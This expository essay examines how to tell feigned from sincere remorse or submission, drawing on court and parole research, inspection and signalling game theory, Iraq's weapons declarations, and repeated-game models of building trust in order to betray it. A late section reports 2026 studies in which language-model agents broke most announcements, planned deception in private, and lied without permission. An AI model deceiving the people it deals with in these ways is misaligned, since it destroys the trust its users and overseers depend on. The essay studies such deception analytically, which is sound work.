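Court decisions regularly depend on whether someone is sorry. Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales list remorse as a reason for a lighter sentence. American federal guidelines recommend a lower range for defendants who accept responsibility, usually by pleading guilty, so the judge can assess an action as well as the defendant's demeanor.

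In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the US Supreme Court considered a man whom the state had forced to take antipsychotic drugs during his murder trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that such drugs could change how a defendant looked to the jury. Jurors could then mistake a drug's effect for a lack of feeling, and Kennedy added that in capital cases a judgement about remorse might decide whether the defendant lived or died.

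Judges don't agree on what remorse looks like. Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues interviewed 23 judges in Connecticut for a study published in 2014, and found that some took certain behaviours as signs of remorse while others took the same behaviours as signs of its absence.

*The 'emotional defendant effect'* (van Doorn and Kunst, 2025) reviewed 32 experiments on how a defendant's emotions affect decisions about guilt and sentencing. The experiments suggest that defendants often do better to show some emotion than none, though not every emotion helps. One explanation is that observers expect a guilty person to be upset and that they distrust someone who stays calm. Anger may make a defendant look dishonest, although an innocent person has good reason to be angry about a false accusation. Remorse shown before the verdict is risky because it can look like an admission of guilt.

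The review gives limited guidance about real courts. The effect appeared almost exclusively among students, who took part in 23 of the 32 experiments. Only two experiments used legal professionals.

Parole boards, which decide whether to release prisoners early, also commonly look for remorse. In 2008, the legal scholar Daniel Medwed described the dilemma this creates for innocent prisoners. An innocent prisoner may seem to lack remorse and stay in prison if he maintains his innocence, but he may go free if he falsely confesses and apologises. He would then be faking remorse without hiding any criminal plan.

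There is little direct evidence that remorse shown at a parole hearing predicts what a person does after release. In a 2005 review of 82 studies of sexual offenders, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found that denying the crime and lacking empathy for the victim had little or no relationship with later sexual or violent offences. Neither is quite the same as lacking remorse, but parole boards may treat both as signs of it.

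Felt guilt may be more informative than performed guilt. June Tangney and colleagues (2014) gave questionnaires to 476 inmates of an American jail and followed them for a year after their release. Those who were more prone to guilt were less likely to offend again. But the questionnaires asked about everyday situations and did not affect anyone's release, so the inmates had little reason to fake their answers, unlike prisoners at a parole hearing.

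The people most willing to fake remorse may also be among the most dangerous. In 2009, Stephen Porter, ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson reported that Canadian offenders with psychopathic traits, which include a lack of remorse, were about 2.5 times as likely as other offenders to get conditional release, despite worse records after earlier releases. In *Cry Me a River*, ten Brinke and Porter attribute such early releases to offenders who pretend to be remorseful and reformed. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the 2009 study did not measure how remorseful the offenders appeared.

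## Tests that a pretender would fail

A manager who can't read remorse in a face can still set up a situation in which a pretender and a sincere employee are likely to behave differently. He first needs to know how sure he has to be.

### How sure the receiver has to be

If a submission is sincere, the receiver gains $G$ by accepting it, because the conflict is over. If it is feigned, he loses $L$. Let $p$ be the probability that it is feigned. Accepting is better than staying on guard when

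$$pL<(1-p)G,$$

which means when $p$ is below $G/(G+L)$. With a loss of 90 and a gain of 10, he should accept only if the probability of feigning is below 10%.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 submitters are pretending, and that the stronger opponent has a test that 80% of pretenders and 10% of sincere submitters fail. Six pretenders and 63 sincere submitters will pass, so about 9% of those who pass are pretending, which is just low enough for him to accept them. He gains 630 from the 63 sincere submitters and loses 540 to the six pretenders. That is a net gain of only 0.9 for each of the 100 people tested, so he shouldn't use the test if giving it loses him more than that per person.

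The test helps only when between about 1.4% and a third of submitters are feigning. If more are, even those who pass are too risky to accept. If fewer are, the stronger opponent should accept even those who fail.

If feigners recognise the test and behave as a sincere person would, they too fail only 10% of the time. Then 27 feigners pass along with the 63 sincere submitters, and the chance that someone who passes is feigning stays at 30%. Far less recognition than this would spoil the test. If just one feigner in twenty recognises it, about seven pass instead of six, and the chance that someone who passes is feigning rises from about 9% to just over 10%.

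If someone passed a second test with the same error rates as well as the first, the chance that they were pretending would fall to 2%, though 13 of the 70 sincere submitters would fail at least one test. These figures assume that the two results are independent, but a feigner who sees through one test will probably see through the next.

### An opportunity that only a pretender would take

The manager could mention that an outside investigator will be in the office on Friday and will see anyone in private. An employee who still plans to complain may go to see the investigator.

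*Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) considers a declining state that wants to know whether a rising one is hostile. While the declining state guards a region closely, a hostile rising state has reason to cooperate, just as a friendly one would. If the declining state withdraws, a hostile one is more likely to try to change the order there, so continued cooperation is better evidence that the rising state is friendly. The declining state can use what it learns to contain hostile states without fighting friendly ones. Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, illustrates the theory with American withdrawal from Eastern Europe at the start of the Cold War and British withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere.

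A patient pretender may let a modest opportunity pass. In the earlier worked example, where the agent expected 12.5 from waiting, she would strike early only if she thought she had at least a 42% chance of winning. To catch her, the receiver has to offer an opening that good, and he may lose as a result. *The false peril of great power retrenchment* (Graefrath, 2024) disputes the conventional view that when a great power withdraws, rivals regularly exploit it at great cost to that power. If the receiver makes the opening safe for himself, it may also look like a trap.

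The manager can also make pretending less rewarding. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, finds that a declining state can reduce the incentive to signal dishonestly by adopting limited containment short of war. A hostile state gains less from faking cooperation if its rival stays partly on guard. Similarly, the manager could accept the apology but keep the employee away from his files for a year.

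Bait can catch people who weren't pretending. An employee might sincerely drop her complaint because she thinks nobody will listen, then revive it when her manager tests her by sending in an investigator. The manager would conclude that she had been pretending, even though she changed her mind because the test gave her someone who would listen.

### Inspections

The manager can also look for the plan himself. Suppose an employee who secretly works on her complaint gains 10 if he doesn't inspect and loses 40 if he catches her. If he inspects with probability $y$, she can expect

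$$10(1-y)-40y=10-50y.$$

This is zero when $y$ is 20%, so inspecting slightly more often than that makes the secret work a losing bet.

If the employee stops breaking her word, inspections find nothing and the inspector has reason to stop too, after which she can start again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no predictable pattern is stable, because one side would always want to change. In equilibrium, both act at random. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) shows that the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting only when the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a violator. If an inspection costs 1 and a catch is worth 10, the employee breaks her word 10% of the time.

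That calculation does not include the size of her penalty. If the penalty for being caught were 90 instead of 40, the manager would need to inspect only 10% of the time, but she would still break her word 10% of the time.

This result depends on both sides adjusting perfectly. Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copied their more successful peers. Chance eventually eliminated either crime or obedience. Crime usually died out when penalties were either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and it did best when they were in between.

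An inspector does better if he can commit himself to a random schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which builds on Michael Maschler's work from the 1960s, shows that the other side then obeys as long as inspections remain. The manager could have someone else draw the dates by lot, so that he can't cut back on searches after the first few find nothing.

An employee who can count the searches may wait until the last one is over before she acts. Suppose the manager can search only once in three weeks, she sees when he searches, and she gains 1 by acting undetected or loses 1 if he catches her. By von Stengel's formula, he should search in the first week with a probability of one quarter. If he hasn't, he should search in the second week with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the third. He saves the search for the last week half of the time because it deters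 her only until he uses it. She can still expect to gain 0.5, so he would do better to hide how many searches he has left.

Inspections can also hinder a plan that they don't uncover. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, the most likely places to build forbidden weapons are also the cheapest. If inspectors watch those places, a state has to pay more to build weapons elsewhere, which makes its promise not to build them easier to believe.

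### Giving up what the plan needs

When the employee hands over her notes, the manager may learn whether she is sincere, but it also protects him if she isn't. If losing the notes would reduce the harm she could do him from 90 to 20, he could accept her submission as long as he thought the chance that she was pretending was below 33%. If he put that chance at 30%, he could accept it without learning anything about her intentions.

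The manager has to know what the plan needs and be sure that she has given up all of it. He can see that the folder is empty, but he can't tell whether she kept a copy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the same difficulty in how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its future AI systems. The rivals would have to verify that the systems they knew about were harmless and that there were no others.

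A sincere submitter may also need the same means for protection. The notes that would support a complaint could help the employee if the manager started bullying her again. Iraqi officials had a similar worry in 1991, because they believed chemical weapons had been essential to surviving the war with Iran.

### Four kinds of cost

A submitter can offer to bear a cost as proof. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies such costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and by whether the final cost depends on what she does. Quek writes about threats, which a state proves by fighting. A submitter has to prove that she won't act against her opponent, so the contingent costs must fall on her if she does.

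| Kind of cost | What the employee offers | Cost if she keeps her word | Cost if she files the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Gives up a bonus of 10 now | 10 | 10 |
| Instalment | Gives up 1 a month for ten months | 10 | 10 |
| Tied hands | Agrees to pay 10 if she files | 0 | 10 |
| Reducible | Deposits 10, which she gets back if she keeps her word | 0 | 10 |

A patient deceiver will accept sunk costs or instalments if her plan is worth enough, as she would with any costly apology. Instalments can even favour her, because she may stop paying once she acts. Tied hands and a deposit would each turn a plan worth 7 to her into a loss of 3, while a sincere employee gives up nothing in the end.

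Contingent costs also guard against changes of mind. A sunk cost paid in January is at best evidence of what the employee wants in January, but a deposit still gives her a reason to keep her word in March, when a new insult might tempt her to revive the complaint. Patell and Guest make a related point about states, whose aims can change as officials come and go or as power increases.

Both contingent costs must exceed the gain from breaking the promise. Tied hands also depend on somebody being able and willing to impose the cost. Patell and Guest note that a state which gained overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and that its voters might not punish it for deceiving an enemy. A deposit avoids these problems because someone else already holds the money. But the employee has to trust that person to return it, and a manager who held it himself could invent a breach.

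Quek tested how convincing the four costs are in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over a territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the first country was to carry out its threat. The signal's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
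| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat more believable than a free one for only one of the four kinds of cost, the reducible kind, which the country could recover by keeping its word. Part of this difference may come from the wording, because the four free threats should have been equally believable, yet their ratings ran from 3.11 for the reducible kind to 4.45. The experiments also measured belief in threats between imaginary countries, so they are only indirect evidence about promises to submit.

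### Questions with known answers

Suppose the employee is hiding ten facts about her complaint, and the manager has secretly learned three of them. He asks her to tell him everything. If she admits five facts chosen at random, the chance that they include all three of his is only 1 in 12. If she knows which three he has, she can admit those and keep hiding the other seven.

Evidence is most useful before the person being tested has seen it. Once she is confronted with a document, she knows she has to explain only that document. People who have sincerely submitted can also fail the test, because they forget things or leave out what embarrasses them. An employee who conceals an insulting message to a colleague may be ashamed of it and no longer planning anything.

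### Iraq's weapons declarations

Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors include examples of both possible mistakes: accepting a false submission and rejecting a largely true one. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a large secret weapons programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later became the agency's director, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold."

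After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection. Economic sanctions would continue until the Council was satisfied. In a lecture on Iraqi and UN records, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) says that Iraqi scientists recommended disclosing everything immediately. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil decided instead to declare only what outsiders already knew. Inspectors soon photographed trucks carrying away equipment for the nuclear programme. Iraq denied that the programme existed, then admitted it when denial became hopeless, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat".

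At first, Iraq's conduct was close to feigned submission. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, reports that Saddam ordered uranium enrichment work to resume. He changed his mind under the threat of renewed force. During 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved their destruction. Its later declarations were still false, but they mostly hid a past programme.

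The CIA concluded in October 1991 that Iraq was hiding things mainly to preserve its future options. Braut-Hegghammer says this judgement was sensible at the time, but argues that nobody seriously revisited it as the evidence changed.

In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Kamil fled to Jordan the next month. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they listed the programmes he knew about and disclosed them all. They also moved boxes of documents to his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. Iraq had usually admitted only what the inspectors' evidence showed, but it disclosed far more when it was unsure what the inspectors knew.

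The disclosure was mostly honest, but it made Iraq look worse. It revealed biological bombs and missile warheads that inspectors had not suspected. The disclosure could mean that Iraq had stopped hiding things, but it also proved that Iraq had hidden them successfully for four years. The CIA later concluded in a review that major concealment had ended in 1995. According to the National Security Archive (2012), which obtained the review, the CIA blamed analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

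*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how the Council became less likely to lift sanctions whether Iraq revealed more or kept denying. Disorder within the government made matters worse. When inspectors returned in late 2002, senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate, and some staff still refused. Others had hidden documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. An order never to mention nerve gas was meant to avoid trouble but looked like an attempt to hide it.

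A government in disorder will fail tests even when its leaders are sincere. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a government is pretending at 30%. If 80% of pretenders fail a test, but disorder makes 60% of sincere governments fail it too, a failure raises that chance only to 36%.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more of the blame on Iraq's opponents, who gave it little reason to think that honesty would end its punishment. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating the next year. A test can't separate those who sincerely submit from those who pretend to if neither group expects to gain by passing.

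When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, the country had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological agents, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Another passage in the same issue says that Saddam had expected to rebuild his arsenal once relations returned to normal. If so, Iraq had not given up the idea of having such weapons, even though it had no active programme.

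The acceptance rule helps explain why so much evidence of disarmament made little difference. Another post on Duck of Minerva argues that the main American motive was to prevent Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have shifted the balance of power. Suppose a government thinks that it would lose 990 by trusting Iraq wrongly and gain 10 by ending the conflict. It should accept Iraq's word only if the chance of deception is below 1%. But if refusing means a war in which it would lose 100 whether or not Iraq is telling the truth, the limit rises to 11%. A government that underestimates its losses from war will therefore demand too much proof.

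### Proving that a plan no longer exists

An employee can prove that she has a draft by showing it to her manager, but she has no similar way to prove that she doesn't have one. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that she has secretly kept a copy, and each search would find it half of the time. His estimate should fall to 18% after one empty search, 10% after two and 5% after three. But if one in twenty employees who pretend to submit keeps the copy somewhere he will never look, his estimate can't fall below about 2%, however often he searches. A manager who tolerates a 10% chance of pretence could eventually accept her submission, but one who demands less than 1% never will.

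Some receivers stop lowering their suspicion when inspections find nothing. Before the 2003 invasion, a former UN inspector wrote in the newspaper Dawn that Iraq had taken the lack of finds after 1995 as proof that nothing remained, "whereas it really meant they were hiding things better." He had reason to doubt Iraq, because it had learned from earlier inspections and inspectors were receiving less information. But if inspectors are more likely to find weapons where some exist, finding none is at least slight evidence that there are none. If a receiver is 60% sure that weapons exist and an inspection would find them half the time, an inspection that finds nothing should lower his estimate to 43%.

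A submitter's history of deception makes the problem worse. According to an excerpt from the CIA review published by Time magazine, analysts who know that a party is an effective deceiver weigh this heavily when they judge it. Iraq's past success at hiding weapons therefore made its empty warehouses weaker evidence that it had disarmed.

People who submit sincerely can prove it more easily if they plan for proof before they give anything up. After his capture, Saddam acknowledged that Iraq had been wrong to destroy weapons without UN supervision. Inspectors wanted to account for every warhead, but they couldn't count what Iraq had already burned, blown up or poured into the ground. An employee who means to give up her complaint should delete the draft in front of someone her manager trusts.

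Braut-Hegghammer finds it hard to see what else Iraq could have done by 2003, apart from being less cautious about information that might look incriminating. But the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the invasion, notes that in 1991 the Council had required Iraq to ban future weapons work by law, and Iraq did not do so until February 2003. Passing the law earlier would have removed one reason for doubt, though it would not have proved that the weapons were gone.

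Even supervised destruction doesn't erase knowledge. Iraqi scientists still knew how to make weapons, and some proposed new programmes after the inspectors left in 1998, though officials turned them down. The employee remembers the quarrel and could rewrite her complaint in an evening. Her manager can't inspect her memory, so a deposit that she would lose if she filed the complaint may reassure him more than another search of her desk.

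## Deception between opponents who meet again and again

A manager who sees his employee every week knows whether she has kept her word before, and he can stop trusting her if she breaks it. A lie that gains her something this week may lose her more later. But she can also keep her word for months so that he believes her lie when it matters most.

### When one lie ends all trust

Repeated meetings can keep free signals honest, as in the model of monkeys' calls from *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (2000), by Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, where one proven lie ends all future trust. A simplified version of the condition for honesty is easy to derive. Suppose a monkey is peaceful for a share $p$ of the time, a lie gains her $g$, and being believed is worth $v$ at each later meeting where she is peaceful. She can expect $w/(1-w)$ more meetings, so a lie does not pay when

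$$g<pv\,\frac{w}{1-w},\qquad\text{or}\qquad w>\frac{g}{g+pv}.$$

In an earlier example, a successful pretence gained the employee 20 but lost her good treatment worth 3 at every later meeting. If she values that treatment at every meeting, $p$ is 1, and the chance of meeting again has to be above 20/23, or about 87%, for the loss to outweigh the gain. If she values it at only half of their meetings, the chance has to be above 93%.

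This assumes that the manager discovers the lie at once. When $w$ is 0.9, she would then lose 27, so she should be honest. If he keeps trusting her for three more meetings, she can expect to lose only 19.7, so she does better by lying. She also does better by lying if he discovers the lie at once but only 70% of the time.

In an experiment on financial markets, Marie Claire Villeval and her co-author found that concern for reputation led people to replace detectable lies with deniable ones. An employee who knows that her manager remembers broken promises might say that she has lost interest in complaining instead of saying that she has deleted her draft complaint, which he could check.

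Permanent distrust also deters less when the manager makes mistakes. If he has a 5% chance at each meeting of wrongly concluding that an honest employee has lied, she will probably lose his trust eventually even if she never lies. Her future good treatment is then worth only 17.7, less than the 20 she would gain by lying.

### Contrition after a mistake

Tit-for-tat players avoid permanent distrust by cooperating in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copying the other player's last move. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) use payoffs of 3 each when both cooperate, 1 each when both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. If one tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the two take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3 until another accident breaks the pattern.

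Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, solves this by giving each player a good or bad standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects loses good standing, unless that player was in good standing and the partner was not. Contrite players defect only when they are in good standing and their partner is not.

| Round | Employee | Manager | Employee's payoff | Manager's payoff |
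|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake and loses her good standing | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates and regains her good standing | Defects and keeps his good standing | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |

The employee shows contrition in round 2 by cooperating while the manager punishes her. Each gets 5 over the first two rounds instead of the 6 they would have had without the mistake. They then cooperate as before.

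She could also defect on purpose and then accept her punishment. The biologist Richard Dawkins described a strategy called Remorseful Prober that does this occasionally. A contrite manager responds as he would to an accident, because he judges only her moves. But she gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so she gains from the trick only if the chance of another round is below two-thirds. If she apologises in words and defects again in round 2, she gets 1 in that round, and the manager keeps defecting until she cooperates.

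False contrition becomes profitable when some rounds matter much more than others. Suppose the payoffs in one round are ten times as large. A deceiver who defects in that round gets 50 instead of the 30 she would get by cooperating. She then accepts punishment in an ordinary round, where she loses 3, and regains her good standing with a net gain of 17. Contrite tit-for-tat punishes every betrayal equally, so a patient deceiver can wait for a round in which she would gain more from betrayal than she would lose from the punishment.

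Contrite players also have trouble when they disagree about what happened. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that the employee has broken her word. He defects to punish her, but she knows she did nothing wrong, so she takes his defection as unprovoked and punishes him in the next round. They keep taking turns punishing each other, each convinced that the other started it, and average 2.5.

Boerlijst and colleagues point out that a strategy called Pavlov also recovers from this kind of mistake. Pavlov players cooperate only if both players made the same move in the previous round, but Pavlov players do very poorly among players who always defect.

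### Building trust in order to spend it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an agent who may be a friend or an enemy. The agent can show reliability only by acting reliably. An enemy may tell the truth while little is at stake, then lie when the gain is large enough to be worth losing all credibility.

Suppose a manager meets an employee twice and decides each time whether to trust her. If she keeps her word, he gains the stake. If she betrays him, she gains the stake and he loses it. The stake is 1 at the first meeting and 10 at the second.

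If 30 of every 100 employees are feigning, all 30 should keep their word at the first meeting. A feigner who betrays the employer at that meeting gains 1 and loses his trust, while one who waits until the second meeting gains 10. At the second meeting, the employer still puts the chance that an employee is feigning at 30%, because every employee has a clean record. He should still trust them all, since he gains 10 from each of the 70 sincere employees and loses 10 to each of the 30 feigners.

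If 60 of every 100 employees were feigning and all of them waited, he would trust nobody at the second meeting, and they would gain nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, 20 of the 60 betray him at the first meeting and 40 wait. Half of the 80 employees with clean records are then feigning, so he would break even on average by trusting one of them, and he does so only one time in ten. A feigner can therefore expect 1 whether she waits or not. A clean record is some evidence of sincerity, because his suspicion leads some feigners to betray him at the first meeting.

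German counter-intelligence seems to have built trust in this way during the Second World War. After capturing members of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, it had them keep transmitting to Moscow. At least at first, the messages included accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe false information later.

Sobel also concludes, more hopefully, that reputation can support long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An enemy who is building a reputation has to be useful in the meantime. In the example with 30 feigners, the manager gains 1 at the first meeting from everyone, including the people who will later betray him.

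### How fast to raise the stakes

The manager could make waiting less attractive by raising the stakes slowly. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analyse repeated cheap talk in which one player controls the stakes. In the equilibria they study, the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict of interest is large.

To see how slow the rise has to be, suppose the stake grows by a factor $r$ at each meeting and a feigner can betray the manager only once. She does better to betray him at once than to wait if

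$$wr<1.$$

When $w$ is 0.9, she has reason to wait only if the stake grows by more than about 11% per meeting. At 10% growth, feigners betray him at the first meeting, when the stake is only 1, and he can then trust the people who remain.

But at that rate the stake takes 25 meetings to grow tenfold, and only about 7% of relationships last that long. A larger $w$ doesn't help, because a feigner who expects more meetings is also more willing to wait. Whatever the value of $w$, fewer than one relationship in ten will last until the stake has grown tenfold. A manager who insists on this much protection will lose most of the benefit of trusting sincere people.

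### A reputation for being tough

The side that demands submission can also build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a game devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that harms both.

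In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it would share the market with a new store. The rival there knows this and opens one. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never starts a price war.

Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has reason to fight early rivals so that later ones will think it may be tough. Suppose a rival gains 0.5 by opening unopposed and loses 0.5 in a price war. In equilibrium, rivals stay away while the probability that the chain is tough exceeds $0.5^n$, where $n$ is the number of towns left. Even if that probability is one in a thousand, nobody opens a shop until nine towns are left.

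A manager may dismiss the first employee who breaks her word, even if losing her harms him, so that other employees believe he punishes every betrayal. He may be pretending to be tougher than he is, just as she pretended to submit. A reputation is worth less when few meetings remain, so both sides should be more suspicious near the end.

### The deception bonus

Sobel's enemy exploits an opponent who reasons correctly about the risk, but a deceiver can gain much more from one who assumes that people will go on behaving as they have so far. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who count how often a player has made each move and ignore the order. Many of its results concern an opponent who chooses the move that would have done best against all of the player's past moves. This rule is sensible if the player picks moves at random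 from a fixed distribution, but a pool shark can exploit it by playing badly until someone bets against her.

Ahmadi and colleagues compare deception with a fixed strategy that the player announces in advance. The strategy can be random, since someone who announces that she will toss a coin is unpredictable but hides nothing about her method. If the best announced strategy earns $u^*$ per round, the deception bonus over $T$ rounds is

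$$\max_{a_1,\ldots,a_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)-Tu^*,$$

where $a_t$ is her move in round $t$ and $b_t$ is the opponent's response to her record.

One of their games can be described as a betting game in which she plays left or right, and he bets on left, bets on right, or sits out for a tiny reward. He wins 1 from her if his bet is correct and loses 1 to her if it is wrong. If she announces that she will toss a coin, he sits out and she earns nothing. If she announces anything more predictable, he can win on average, so $u^*$ is zero.

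She does much better by simply alternating. He bets on left when he has no record to go on.

| Round | Her record so far | His choice | Her move | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Bets on left | Right | 1 |
| 2 | 1 right | Bets on right | Left | 1 |
| 3 | 1 right, 1 left | Sits out | Right | 0 |
| 4 | 2 right, 1 left | Bets on right | Left | 1 |
| 5 | 2 right, 2 left | Sits out | Right | 0 |

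The last two rows then repeat, so she earns half a point per round. Over 100 rounds she earns 51, whereas announced play would have earned her nothing. Anyone who looked at the order of her moves would soon spot the pattern and win every round.

Another of their games is closer to feigned submission. She has a third move, a strike, which gains her a large amount if he is sitting out and nothing if he is betting. If the strike is worth 50, she can earn 52 in three rounds by playing right, left and then strike. He sits out because her balanced record makes it look safe. He would not have sat out if she had announced more than a tiny chance of striking.

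Some opportunities take far more preparation. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the deceiver gains nothing until she has balanced her record exactly. With five moves to choose from, she may need 12,901 rounds to collect her only reward. Few agents could keep up a pretence that long without someone noticing or the relationship ending.

### When deception gains little

Other games have no deception bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which the deceiver would gain 10 if her opponent made a certain choice, but he always does better by making the other one, so nothing in her record can change his mind. A manager who locks his files every night because it takes two seconds is in the same position.

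Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in randomly generated games, with 500 trials per setting. The bonus was much larger when one player's gain was always the other's loss. When the players' payoffs were independent, it was small on average, perhaps because such games often contain outcomes that suit both sides. So an employee who could get most of what she wants through an honest agreement has less to gain from deceiving her manager.

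Finding the best deception can be very hard. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a sequence of moves guaranteed to earn even a fixed fraction of the best possible total, so no fast method works for every game unless many famously hard problems also have fast solutions. But this result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't mean a manager is safe. With three moves and 25 rounds, a computer can find the best plan by checking fewer than 3,300 combinations of counts, and the deceiver in the betting game didn't need a computer.

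An opponent can protect himself better with a different learning rule. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Yishay Mansour and others on rules that limit a deceiver to what she could earn with an announced strategy. One such approach is to look back at every round in which he made a particular choice and ask whether another choice would have been better. In the betting game, he would notice that after the first round she played left every time he bet on right, so he should have bet on left in those rounds.

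So the manager can't rely on an employee's overall record alone. If she has kept 95 of 100 promises, he should check whether she broke the other five when he wasn't watching. These learning rules limit a deceiver's average gain over many rounds, but they can't undo a single betrayal that gets the manager fired.

Acquiring skill at deception may also require a sacrifice. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) model a population in which smarter players can sometimes deceive simpler ones, but their extra intelligence reduces their payoff. They define the effective cost of deception as the lowest ratio of that reduction to the chance of fooling the simplest opponents. If the reduction is 1 and the deceiver fools the simplest opponents a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 4. Under certain assumptions, cooperation is stable only if the gain from cheating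 is less than the effective cost. Players in the model meet at random, so this restraint on cheating doesn't depend on anyone remembering past lies.

### Language models that remember lies

Recent simulations with language models show that remembering past lies doesn't always prevent new ones. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6 in six games. In each of ten rounds, groups of five agents made private plans, announced their moves and then acted. Afterwards they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and saw how the others had rated them before the next round began.

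The models broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. In the conditions with the most deception, the model had already stated its intention to deceive in its private plan in more than 90% of cases.

In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each has an incentive to order an expensive meal. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT agents broke at least 90% in every round, and their trust in one another stayed so close to the minimum that further lies could do little to lower it.

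When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round while the others earned 2.62. The Llama agent apparently kept treating the others' announcements as commitments, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, announcements became honest and trust rose, but payoffs did not improve. The agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then did so.

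In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that competed for resources and could declare their next attack. Some lied about their attacks without having permission to lie. Agents used up the shared environment more slowly when they had information about its state and about their neighbours' past honesty.

### What to do after a lie comes out

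A manager who catches the employee in a false submission has to decide how long to distrust her. Permanent distrust deters the largest lies, but smaller ones need less. If good treatment is worth 3 per meeting to her and $w$ is 0.9, losing his trust for $n$ meetings costs her

$$27(1-0.9^n).$$

| Gain from the lie | Meetings without trust needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 13 |
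| 25 | 25 |
| 30 | No length is enough |

Shorter punishments are especially useful when the manager makes mistakes. If he wrongly accuses an honest employee at 5% of meetings, as before, he needs three meetings without trust, instead of two, to deter a lie worth 5. An honest employee can then expect good treatment worth 26.7 over the whole relationship, including the current meeting, compared with 20.7 if he never forgave anyone.

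Forgiving strategies also do well in other models where players make mistakes. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares limited retaliation with permanent punishment in games where players can revise their moves until a deadline. When players sometimes err, limited retaliation can lead to higher payoffs. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), players take turns to move, and a strategy called Forgiver punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again. Two Forgivers recover from an accidental defection in three rounds, while two tit-for-tat players don't recover until one of them makes another mistake. But a player who cheats deliberately can exploit anyone who keeps returning to cooperation.

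The manager can also limit his renewed trust in the employee to matters where a lie would gain her little. If she is likely to leave soon, even permanent distrust deters only small lies, so he could give her routine work and keep her away from the files. Keeping a few promises on small matters would not justify restoring her access, because a patient deceiver would do the same.

Never accepting her submission again is much riskier, because someone who can't surrender has to keep fighting. In the earlier example of two animals fighting over food, the winner should refuse a known cheat's later submissions only if more than half of them would be false.

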